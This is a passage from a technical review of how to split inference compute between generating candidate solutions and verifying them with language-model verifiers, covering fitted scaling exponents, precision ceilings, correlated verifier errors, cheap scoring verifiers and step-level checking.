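The limits of the grid are a bigger problem. For the small models, the smallest setting was one candidate with one check, which used 3 units, and the largest was 128 candidates with 128 checks each, which used 32,896. The grid has only one setting at each of those budgets, and above about 16,400 units it forces both N and K to be at least 64. On logarithmic axes, a straight line between the smallest and largest settings has an exponent of 0.52 for both N and K. If the fitted budgets run close to these extremes, the grid therefore pulls the two exponents toward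 each other. Because this would narrow the gap between them, the faster growth of N is unlikely to be an artifact of the grid's limits, and the true gap may be wider than the reported one. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which examines a different fitting method by Hoffmann and colleagues, also lists sampling that is off-center from the optimum as a source of bias.

The steps in N are also coarse. Because N doubles from one curve to the next, the best N stays the same over a range of budgets and then jumps. In Singhi and colleagues' illustration, N = 16 is best from about 128 units to about 256. Over the whole grid, N can take only eight values for the small models and seven for the large one. Noise in the success rates, measured on 128 problems, could easily move a jump to the wrong place. If a line is drawn between the ends of a thousandfold range of budgets, one wrong doubling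 at either end changes N's exponent by 0.10. At a fixed cost, doubling N also means roughly halving K, so the gap between the exponents changes by about 0.20, which is more than the small Llama's whole gap of 0.18. A fit through many points is less sensitive, but Singhi and colleagues give no error bars on the exponents. The order of the exponents is more convincing than their values, because it was the same for all three models and the gaps for the other two are wider (0.43 and 0.26).

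Error bars would not settle the matter either, because they reflect sampling noise, and a change in the experiment's design can move an exponent much further. Hoffmann and colleagues resampled their data and got a narrow interval for the model-size exponent, 0.488 to 0.502 with their first method. The earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had put it at 0.73, partly because it used the same training schedule for runs of different lengths. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their rule on a new case by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%. Singhi and colleagues report no similar test of their rule at a budget outside the grid.

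All three fits also share one dataset and one selection rule. A weighted vote, which benefits from agreement among candidates, might favor more candidates and fewer checks than best-of-N does. The grid also gives every candidate the same number of checks. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) describes a policy that ranks candidates with a reward score that takes little compute, then uses its limited verifier calls on the highest-ranked ones. A single K per candidate wouldn't describe such a policy. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, warns against treating the best configuration tested as the best one possible. That warning applies to the "optimal" N and K here, which are the best settings for one procedure on one grid.

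At larger budgets, the exponent for K is the one more likely to fail, because the fit ignores correlation between verdicts. A verifier that misjudges a candidate once tends to misjudge it again. In *VStress* (2026), five calls to the same verifier gave a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong items) of 72.2%, against about 71.9% for a single call. The stronger verifier that Shi and Jin trained gained more from repetition. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 solutions rose from 94.5% with 2 checks to 97.5% with 64, but it also leveled off.

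In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) separated random from systematic error in how models rank their own solutions. More compute reduced the random error, while the systematic error fell at first and then approached a plateau. They estimate that systematic error makes up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error as compute grows. Once extra calls no longer change which candidate wins, the best K stops rising, so its exponent falls to 0 and, by the cost formula, the exponent for N rises to 1. A single power law fitted up to K = 128 can't capture this change, and extending it to much larger budgets would probably overestimate the best K.

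No later study appears to have refitted the two exponents. In an October 2026 paper, Iyengar still treats 0.57 and 0.39 as the rule to beat and criticizes only how well it transfers to other settings. The nearest independent evidence is from Chen and colleagues, whose verifier scores partial solutions during a search. They varied the number of generation steps between checks and found that, on most models and datasets, less frequent checking became more competitive as the budget grew. This agrees with Singhi and colleagues that extra compute should go disproportionately to generation. But it also favors fewer checks on each solution at larger budgets, whereas K still rises under their rule. A refit would need no new sampling, because Singhi and colleagues have published their models' solutions and checks as *sc-genrm-scaling*. Resampling the problems in that data would give the missing error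 bars, and scoring the same candidates with a weighted vote would show how much the exponents depend on best-of-N.

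## Why do further verification calls stop helping?

A verifier tends to repeat its errors, which limits how much extra calls can help. A formula from Iyengar shows how this happens in accept/reject selection, where the system submits a candidate chosen at random from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects every candidate, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

### The success formula

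Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the verifier accepts correct candidates at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f.

1. The chance that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it is a = τp.
2. The chance that a candidate is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway is f(1 − p). The verifier's overall acceptance rate is therefore b = τp + f(1 − p).
3. The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − b)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − b)^N.
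4. Each accepted candidate is correct with probability a/b, however many others the verifier accepts.

Multiplying the probabilities in steps 3 and 4 gives

P(success) = (a/b) × (1 − (1 − b)^N)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first stays the same, so success can't exceed a/b, the precision ceiling. The formula treats candidates for the same problem as independent, and Iyengar warns that near-duplicate answers could make it inaccurate, especially at large N.

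The ceiling is easier to interpret as odds. Before verification, the odds that a candidate is correct are p/(1 − p), and acceptance multiplies them by τ/f. With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the odds go from 3:7 to 9:7, so the ceiling is 9/16, or 56.3%. Extra calls can raise the ceiling only if they increase τ/f, the ratio of the true acceptance rate to the false acceptance rate.

Rearranging the results in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) gives the ceiling's advantage over submitting an unchecked candidate as p(1 − p)(τ − f)/b, which is 26 points in the example. The advantage falls to zero if the verifier accepts right and wrong candidates at the same rate.

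### The earlier argument from false acceptances

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already argued that false acceptances limit the accuracy resampling can reach at any budget. On two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, they used each task's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine whether a program was correct. Drawing more programs doesn't change the probability that a passing program is wrong, so a weak model can't catch up by resampling if its passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts. Several of the models they tested could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited samples.

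More attempts can also do harm when a wrong submission has consequences, such as a bug in deployed software. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this by modelling how Llama-3.1-8B performs on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy (solved on 87% of attempts), the rest are hard (solved on 13%), and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 84% are correct. This falls to 42% for programs that first pass on the third attempt, because most tasks still without a passing program by then are hard. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even when computation is free. In their measurements on real samples, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models.

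The false acceptance rate f also depends on which model writes the candidates, so a developer who changes the generator has to measure it again. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model can still have the higher ceiling because it writes fewer wrong programs.

### One call or three

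In the earlier example, p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Here, each candidate and each verification call uses one unit of the budget. With three calls per candidate, the system accepts a candidate if at least two of them accept it. This is a majority verdict on one candidate, not a majority vote over final answers. If the three calls err independently, the majority accepts 97.2% of correct candidates instead of 90%, and 21.6% of wrong ones instead of 30%. The ceiling rises from 56.3% to 65.9%.

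| Budget (units) | N with one call | Success | N with three calls | Success, independent calls | Success, calls that always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 52.1% | 2 | 45.4% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 8 | 55.9% | 4 | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| 32 | 16 | 56.2% | 8 | 65.2% | 55.9% |

With a budget of 8 units, three verification calls per candidate leave enough for only two candidates, and both are wrong about half the time. At 32 units, the method with one call per candidate is already close to its maximum accuracy, so it works better to generate fewer candidates and check them more thoroughly.

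Even independent verification calls eventually stop helping when the budget is fixed. With five calls on each of five candidates, which takes 30 units, success rises slightly to 67.2%. With fifteen calls on each of two candidates, it drops to 49.9%. The ceiling at fifteen calls is close to 90%, but two candidates are too few to get near it.

The last column shows the case where the three calls always agree. The second and third calls then add no information, and the method does exactly as well as it would with a single call and half the budget. Fixed test programs are close to this extreme, since running the same deterministic test twice gives the same result.

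### Errors that repeat

Language-model verifiers fall between the two extremes. Iyengar represents this by giving each candidate its own probability q of being accepted, independently, on each call. As the number of calls K grows, the majority verdict accepts almost every candidate with q above one half and rejects almost every candidate with q below it. More calls therefore reduce the randomness in the verdict, but they don't help reject a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts more than half the time.

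Suppose the verifier accepts each correct candidate with probability q = 0.9. For a quarter of the wrong candidates, q is also 0.9, and for the rest it is 0.1. The average false acceptance rate is still 0.3, so a single call has the same ceiling as before. The table shows the ceiling for a majority verdict as K rises.

| Calls per candidate (K) | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Calls that always agree |
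|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 65.9% | 61.2% | 56.3% |
| 9 | 81.3% | 63.1% | 56.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 63.2% | 56.3% |

With partly shared errors, three calls achieve most of the possible improvement. The limit is 63.2% because the verifier treats a quarter of the wrong candidates exactly as it treats correct ones, and neither more calls nor a better way of combining the verdicts can distinguish them. Measuring τ and f from single calls wouldn't reveal the problem, since all three columns start from the same values.

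A standard statistical formula summarizes how much information correlated verdicts contain. If any two have error correlation ρ, then averaging K of them reduces noise only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

As K grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges like them could raise that to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

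If each call takes one unit of compute, going from three such judges to nine raises the compute per candidate from 4 units to 10 but adds only half an effective vote. Having the judges reason in writing before answering didn't help either, as it raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried more elaborate ways of combining the verdicts, some of which used the correct labels to weight the judges. Apart from one method with unstable results, these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

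More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average. Their error correlation was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

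Having more effective votes doesn't make the weaker panel better, because effective votes measure only how much verdicts repeat each other. On the same 400 pairs, the majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3% of the time, while a mixed panel of six strong and five small judges had more effective votes (3.8) but was right 91.5% of the time.

Both studies mostly compare different models, while K usually counts repeated calls to the same model, which are probably more correlated. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Neither study had judges check long mathematical solutions, so the exact values may not carry over to that task.

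### When extra calls lower the ceiling

Repeated errors can make a majority verdict worse than a single call. Let T_K and F_K be the rates at which a majority of K calls accepts correct and wrong candidates, so that T_1 = τ and F_1 = f. The ceiling depends on T_K/F_K, by the same odds calculation as before. Iyengar proves that K calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

F_K / F_1 > T_K / T_1

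In words, the majority verdict lowers the ceiling if it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. (K is odd, to avoid ties.)

Iyengar gives an example with p = 0.4. The verifier's chance of accepting a wrong candidate on each call is q = 0.75 for 60% of wrong candidates and q = 0.05 for the rest, so a single call accepts 47% of them. With unlimited calls, a majority vote accepts all of the first group and none of the second, which raises the rate to 60%. If the verifier always accepts 90% of correct candidates and always rejects the other 10%, extra calls leave τ at 0.9, and the ceiling falls from 56.1% to 50.0%.

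A rise in false acceptances doesn't by itself lower the ceiling. Suppose the wrong candidates stay the same but the verifier accepts each correct candidate with probability q = 0.6. Unlimited calls then raise true acceptances from 60% to 100%, a larger proportional increase than the one in false acceptances, so the ceiling rises from 46.0% to 52.6%. A developer therefore has to know how verdicts are spread over both correct and wrong candidates to predict the effect of more calls.

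### Measurements with eight judges

Iyengar tested these predictions on published verdicts from eight language-model judges. The judges had assessed answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which wrote 100 candidates for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and each of 646 GPQA questions. Each simulated call used the verdict of one randomly chosen judge. The table compares one call with the majority verdict of nine calls.

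| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct candidates | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Acceptance of wrong candidates | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Average precision ceiling | about 72%, unchanged | 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Change in success at N = 4 | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Change in success at N = 16 | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +3.3 points |
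| Change in success at N = 64 | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, the extra calls added nothing because the judges made too many of the same errors. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single call accepted 50.7% of wrong answers, and if the judges had erred independently at that rate, six or more would have accepted only about 15% of them. Nine calls lowered the ceiling for 61% of the problems, although the average across problems hardly changed.

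On GPQA, nine verification calls raised the ceiling on success for 86% of the questions. The gain in success grew with the number of candidates (N) because a higher ceiling matters little until there are enough candidates to approach it.

The GPQA gains come from comparisons at the same N, not the same compute. If a verification call uses as much compute as generating a candidate, each candidate takes 10 units with nine calls and 2 units with one. Iyengar also compared fixed values of K at equal compute, over budgets from 16 to 1,024 units. On GPQA, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best allocation on average, and always using one call scored 2.6 points below it. On MATH-500, the gaps were 1.7 points with nine calls and 0.1 with one. So extra calls improved GPQA results at some budgets, even at equal compute, but nine was too many to use at every budget.

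With the judges' acceptance rates pooled over all GPQA questions, the formula predicted gains of 3.7, 7.3 and 10.0 points, at least twice the measured gains. The judges' rates for both correct and wrong candidates varied with the difficulty of the question, which pooled rates don't reflect. A forecast that used each question's own candidates and verdicts was within 0.2 points of the measured gain at every N.

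### Choosing the highest score

Singhi and colleagues used best-of-N with averaged verdicts, which keeps information that a majority verdict discards. In the running example with three independent calls, a candidate that all three accept is correct 92.0% of the time and one that only two accept is correct 35.5% of the time, but a majority verdict treats them the same.

With ties broken at random, Iyengar's formula for best-of-N gives success rates for this example of 48.8% at 8 units, 69.8% at 16 and 85.3% at 32, up from 45.4%, 59.5% and 65.2%. As N grows, success approaches the precision of the candidates with the highest possible score, here 92.0%, instead of the average precision of all accepted candidates. Extra calls also make the score finer, so fewer candidates tie for first place. This may partly explain why Singhi and colleagues needed about 32 calls for good results.

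Shared errors still reduce the success rate with best-of-N. If the verifier accepts a quarter of wrong candidates as readily as correct ones, as in the earlier example, success at 32 units falls from 85.3% to 62.5%, and the limit is again 63.2%.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that best-of-N with ever more candidates has the same ceiling as accept/reject selection with an ever stricter threshold. If a verifier outputs a score, raising the acceptance threshold lowers both τ and f. Plotting τ against f for every threshold gives the verifier's ROC curve. At the strictest end of the curve, both rates approach zero, and the slope there is the limiting value of τ/f. Using that slope in place of τ/f in the odds calculation gives the ceiling for both selection rules.

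Before the limit, accept/reject selection does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates, provided the system stops at the first acceptance and the ROC curve is concave (its slope never increases as f rises). Best-of-N always generates all N candidates, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues show that stopping at the first acceptance takes 1/b candidates on average. With one call in the running example, that is about 2.1 candidates, or 4.2 units, and success is already at the ceiling of 56.3%. Always generating four candidates takes 8 units and gives 52.1%. Stopping at the first acceptance adds waiting time, because the system must check each candidate before deciding whether to generate the next.

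Submitting the top-scoring candidate works only if the verifier's highest scores are reliable. Iyengar tested this with a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring candidate was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection using the judges' accept/reject verdicts. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

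A trial with few candidates may not reveal such differences. Accuracy at small N depends mostly on how the verifier handles typical candidates, while the ceiling depends only on its highest scores. Dorner and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B to generate answers to GSM8K problems and compared Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy at low compute, but a clear gap opened as the number of candidates grew.

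## Does a cheaper form of checking change the answer?

Written checks take up most of the compute in the experiments so far, because a generative verifier writes roughly as much text per check as the generator writes per candidate, or more. A scoring verifier writes nothing and can be a much smaller model. Montgomery and colleagues trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to judge candidates from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model about 21 times its size. Scoring takes so little compute that how the budget is divided hardly matters until the budget is large.

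### Training a small scoring verifier

Montgomery and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They prepared the training data in five steps:

1. They took 32,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection of math problems, and left out any that closely resembled a test problem.
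2. They collected one solution to each problem from each of ten reasoning models.
3. These models reason at length before they write out a solution. The researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the solution.
4. A program compared each final answer with the reference answer.
5. They threw out problems where all ten solutions were right or all ten were wrong, which left 11,420 problems.

In training, they compared every correct solution with every wrong one. If the correct solution scores r₁ and the wrong one r₂, the loss for the pair is

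−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The loss is 0.13 when the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the incorrect one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. A small extra term keeps the scores close to zero. Only differences between scores affect the main term, so the verifier learns to rank solutions rather than estimate how often the generator succeeds.

### Combining scores with votes

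Montgomery and colleagues tested best-of-N and two rules that also use agreement among the candidates: the weighted vote and pessimistic verification, the rule with a penalty for rare answers that Shi and Jin devised for Heimdall. For an answer that n of the N candidates give,

weighted vote = sum of the n scores

pessimistic score = average of the n scores − α × ln N / (n + 1)

The penalty comes from the study of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a high average after one or two pulls may be luck. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0, only the average score counts, and at very large α, the rule becomes a majority vote.

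The table applies both rules to five candidates for the shirt problem, where the right answer is $50. The scores are invented, and α is 0.5.

| Final answer | Verifier scores | Total | Average | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| $50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| $60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The weighted vote selects $48, because its three low scores add up to more than one high score. Pessimistic verification selects $50. Its penalty puts the $60 candidate below $48, even though $60 has the higher average. A lone candidate would need a score of at least 0.54 to beat the three that agree on $48.

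Montgomery and colleagues found that α = 0.5 worked best on problems held out from training. Shi and Jin used 0.1, which suits a more accurate verifier. Shi and Jin's version also counts repeated checks as evidence, so the penalty becomes α × ln(NK) / (nK + 1). With 16 checks per candidate (K = 16) and α still at 0.5, the penalty on a lone candidate in the example would fall from 0.40 to 0.13.

The next table gives the percentage of problems solved with 32 candidates per problem.

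| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single candidate, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On its own, the verifier chooses answers less accurately than a majority vote on all three math sets. Combined with the vote, it improves on plain voting by 0.5 to 2.5 points on every test set, including GPQA's science questions, although it was trained only on math.

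On either AIME set, the gain is less than one problem out of 30. Montgomery and colleagues report 95% intervals of about half a point, but these reflect only which candidates were drawn, not which problems were in the test. The gain's consistency is better evidence, since it appeared on all four test sets and, on AIME, also held for smaller generators, down to 1.5 billion parameters. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports a similar result with a different lightweight verifier on MATH-500. With two candidates, where a majority vote can't break a tie, the weighted vote reached 72.7% and the majority vote 70.0%. The two combined rules perform too similarly for these tests to show which is better.

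### Where the saving comes from

Montgomery and colleagues measured operations and running time on AIME 2025, using a single H100 chip. Two written checks took twice as many operations as one.

| Work on 32 candidates | Operations | Compared with generation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating them | 2.0 × 10^16 | 100% | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring each once | 4.1 × 10^14 | 2% | 1.66 seconds |
| One Heimdall check each | 3.1 × 10^16 | 155% | not reported |
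| Two Heimdall checks each | 6.2 × 10^16 | 310% | 3,424 seconds |

One round of Heimdall checks takes about 76 times as many operations as one round of scoring. This is because Heimdall has 32 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the scoring model, and processes 3.6 times as many tokens per check.

Deleting the reasoning text accounts for part of that. If the scoring verifier read everything the generator wrote, scoring would add about 1.5/32, or 4.7%, to the operations instead of 2.0%. The deletion also improves accuracy. Montgomery and colleagues trained and tested a second verifier with the reasoning included, and it did worse under all three selection rules.

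Two rounds of Heimdall checks take about 2,060 times as long as scoring but only 151 times as many operations. The remaining factor of 14 in time comes mostly from the speed of parallel reading.

In the compute formula N(1 + rλK), the scoring verifier has a size ratio r of 0.047 and a length ratio λ of about 0.43, counting the tokens it reads. It returns the same score every time it reads the same text, so K is 1. Generating and scoring a candidate therefore takes 1.02 times as much compute as generating it alone, and 32 scored candidates take as much as 32.6 unscored ones. A developer can score every candidate once and use the rest of the budget to generate more candidates.

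The saving disappears if the scoring verifier is larger than the generator. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter scoring verifier with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. They estimated that scoring raised the compute for 25 candidates from 44.6 to 253.1 trillion operations, a factor of 5.7, which matches the formula for r = 4.67 and λ = 1.

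Their results allow a rough comparison at equal compute, because five scored candidates took 52.0 trillion operations, slightly more than 25 unscored ones. A weighted vote over the five solved 78.0% of MATH problems, against 76.5% for a majority vote over the 25. The two methods were level on OlympiadBench, a harder math set. On the science, commonsense and logic sets, the majority vote was ahead by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The verifier was trained on data from MATH, so scoring candidates beat generating more of them only on the kind of problem it had trained on.

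### When written checks overtake

Heimdall's written checks are more accurate than the small verifier's scores and, with enough compute, lead to better results. Montgomery and colleagues compared the two methods using pessimistic verification for both. With one Heimdall check per candidate, scoring did better at every N they tested, up to 128. With two checks, Heimdall overtook scoring at about 2.2 × 10^16 operations per problem, or 22.5 minutes on one chip. By their timings, that is enough for about 30 scored candidates, or about seven with two Heimdall checks each.

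The paper's headline figure is a 15.3-point lead for scoring over Heimdall at a budget of 13.8 minutes. That is only enough time to generate one candidate (273 seconds) and check it twice with Heimdall (552 seconds), so there are no other candidates to choose from. The scoring method chooses among about 16 candidates in that time, and a plain majority vote over the same 16 would probably have most of the lead. At 15.7 minutes, which is enough for four candidates with two Heimdall checks each, the lead falls to 2.8 points.

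The crossover depends on Heimdall being as large as the generator and writing checks about one and a half times as long as the candidates. A generative verifier that was smaller or wrote shorter checks would overtake sooner. The crossover also depends on how soon extra candidates stop helping, which varies with the generator and the problems. When measured in minutes, it depends on the chip too.

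At much larger budgets, written checks have a substantial advantage on AIME 2025. Shi and Jin found that voting leveled off at 70%, while 256 candidates from the same generator with 64 Heimdall checks each reached 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 problems. This took 16,640 long responses per problem. At least one candidate was correct on 28 problems, so Heimdall failed to select an available correct answer on three. Four problems had only one correct candidate among the 256, and Heimdall selected it for one of them.

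As on AIME 2024, extra checks eventually stopped improving Heimdall's verdicts, at about 96% accuracy. Shi and Jin also measured accuracy across a grid of N and K values and found that, as the budget grows, a developer should raise both but raise N more often. The exponents that Singhi and colleagues fitted have the same order, even though Shi and Jin used a stronger verifier and a different selection rule.

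### Quick checks before slow ones

Some methods between a score and a full written check get more from a generative verifier for less compute. A verdict alone leaves out how confident the verifier was. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) instead calculates a fine-grained score from the model's probabilities. One call scored this way matched 16 calls to a judge that gave discrete scores. Repeating the fine-grained call 16 times raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%.

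In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that writes a long check only when short ones disagree. For a short check, it skips its reasoning and goes almost straight to a verdict, which uses 27 to 40 times fewer tokens. Without special training, short checks are unreliable. When a model judged math solutions this way, only 39% to 56% of the errors it reported were real. The researchers therefore trained the verifier's short checks by reinforcement learning on 1,526 examples, rewarding it for locating the first error or for correctly reporting that there was none.

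At test time, the verifier runs several quick checks on a solution and accepts their verdict if enough of them agree. Otherwise it runs slow checks, one for every eight quick ones. Suppose a quick check uses one-thirtieth of the tokens of a slow one. Eight quick checks then use about 27% of the tokens of a slow check, and if too few of them agree, the verifier adds one slow check. This uses fewer tokens than giving every solution one slow check as long as fewer than 73% of solutions need the slow check.

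The procedure loses some accuracy. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a math solution, 64 slow checks scored an F1 of 86.3. F1 is high only if the verifier both finds errors and passes correct solutions. Starting with 128 quick checks scored 80.8 and used the equivalent of at most about 20 slow checks. Agreement can also mislead, because quick checks that share an error will agree on the wrong verdict and never trigger a slow check.

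The full system also saves tokens on generation. When the generator writes a word such as "hmm", which often means it is rechecking a finished answer, the system stops it if the answer looks complete. If the verifier then finds an error, the generator gets one more attempt with the error pointed out. On AIME 2024, early stopping alone cut token use to 67% of the usual number. Adding the verifier and second attempts raised token use to 96% and accuracy from 56.6% to 73.3%, a gain of five problems out of 30. Some of that gain must come from the second attempt, so it doesn't measure the value of checking alone. In the published version, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) report 83.3% on AIME 2024. They also report that the verifier beats GenPRM-32B, a larger model that checks every step in writing, with about 2.3 times fewer operations.

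Compute can be saved in the same way across candidates. Zhou and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter judge score every candidate and sent only the best four to a 14-billion-parameter judge. With up to eight candidates per problem, this method solved 85.13% of problems. A majority vote over 16 candidates solved 85.12% but used 2.4 times as many tokens, weighted by model size. A vote over eight solved 84.53% and used only 22% more weighted tokens than the two-judge method.

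### How often to check within a solution

A verifier can also score a solution while the generator is still writing it, so that the system can drop bad attempts early. In beam search, the verifier scores every partial solution after each step (usually a paragraph), and only the best ones continue. Best-of-N is the opposite extreme, with one check at the end. Chen and colleagues studied the range between the two with a search that checks every g steps:

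1. The verifier scores all the partial solutions, and the search keeps the best B₁.
2. The generator extends each of these by g − 1 steps without any checks.
3. It then writes B₂ alternative next steps for each one, and the cycle repeats.

For solutions of L steps, their cost model gives

steps written = B₁(g − 1 + B₂)L/g

checks = B₁B₂L/g

With B₁ = 16, B₂ = 4 and L = 12, checking after every step (g = 1) takes 768 written steps and 768 checks. Checking every third step takes 384 written steps and 256 checks. The generator writes half as much because it branches less often.

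Most of the calculated saving comes from this reduction in writing. Chen and colleagues count each check as one token of processing, which leaves out the text the verifier reads. Counting that text would raise the compute for verification, but frequent checks still wouldn't use much more compute per token, because with caching the verifier reads each new token once, however often it gives a score. This fits the estimates by Fadeeva and colleagues, in which beam search with a check at every step and a weighted vote with checks at the end both took about 17 billion operations per generated token.

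The best interval between checks depended on the generator. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest tested, did best on MATH-500 with a check every third step, reaching about 88% accuracy with roughly a quarter of the compute that step-by-step checking needed for 87.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model without special math training, did best with a check after every step. One reason a strong generator needs fewer checks is that adjacent scores provide much the same information. Over half of the score changes across two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range.

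Chen and colleagues then chose g separately for each difficulty level, using 250 other MATH problems. With 64 candidates, this solved 90.1% of MATH-500 using about half the operations, compared with 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for best-of-N. The strongest baseline, a version of beam search that keeps its branches more diverse, solved 89.2%, so the compute saving is more convincing than the accuracy gain. The method also relies on MATH's difficulty labels, which ordinary questions don't have.

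Chen and colleagues found that sparser checking became more competitive as the budget grew, but Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) argue in a theoretical paper, *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, that step-by-step checking works better above some budget. Their experiment supports this only for hard problems, where the lead of step-by-step checking grew from 2.6 points with 4 candidates to 7.7 with 32. On easy problems, best-of-N stayed ahead by more than 2 points at both budgets. They matched budgets by generated tokens, which leaves out the compute used for the checks. Their theory also uses the same symbol for difficulty and the chance of success, so its predictions about hard problems are unreliable.

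Frequent checks can lower accuracy as well as raise cost, because each check gives the verifier another chance to misdirect the search. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports an example with coding agents, which are models that work on software over many steps. The agents resolved 72.28% of tasks at 1.02 times the usual cost when the verifier checked 0.47% of their steps, but only 67.16% when the same verifier checked every step.

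Fadeeva and colleagues saw this in beam search, which did worse with larger budgets on two kinds of problem outside the verifier's training data. On one problem about prime numbers, the search kept adding terms to a sequence. Each line was correct and received a near-perfect score, but none brought the solution closer. Their alternative uses two scores, one for whether a step is correct and one for whether the solution is likely to succeed from there. The generator proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with a probability that rises with both scores. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favoring those with higher scores. The system writes five solutions this way and chooses the final answer by majority vote.

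| Method | MATH | Average of five test sets | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 25 | 76.5% | 56.2% | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote over 25 | 80.5% | 59.4% | 253.1 |
| Beam search, step scores only | 77.4% | 46.0% | 338.9 |
| Beam search with a vote, success scores only | 79.0% | 60.7% | 216.5 |
| Guided steps with a vote | 81.1% | 63.1% | 290.2 |

On MATH, guiding the generator as it writes adds little to a weighted vote at the end. It helps more on the other datasets, where the small generator is less often right and the verifier's scores are less reliable. Random acceptance keeps the five solutions different, so a misleading score is less likely to lead them all to the same mistake. Fadeeva and colleagues also fixed the number of solutions times the number of proposals per step at 36 and varied the split. Six to nine solutions, with four to six proposals per step,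 usually worked best.

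## When is a larger verifier worth its cost?

A verifier can also be much larger than the generator, since a more capable model may catch errors a small one misses. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model checks eight candidates from an 8-billion-parameter generator once each, and each check is as long as a candidate. The formula N(1 + rλK) gives a total of 8 × (1 + 8.75) = 78 units of compute, where one unit is the compute the small model uses to generate one solution. The checks account for 70 of those units. The large model uses 8.75 units to generate a solution, so it could generate about nine solutions with the same budget.

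Dividing the total by r gives the number of large-model solutions that the budget could have bought instead:

N(1 + rλK) / r = N/r + λKN

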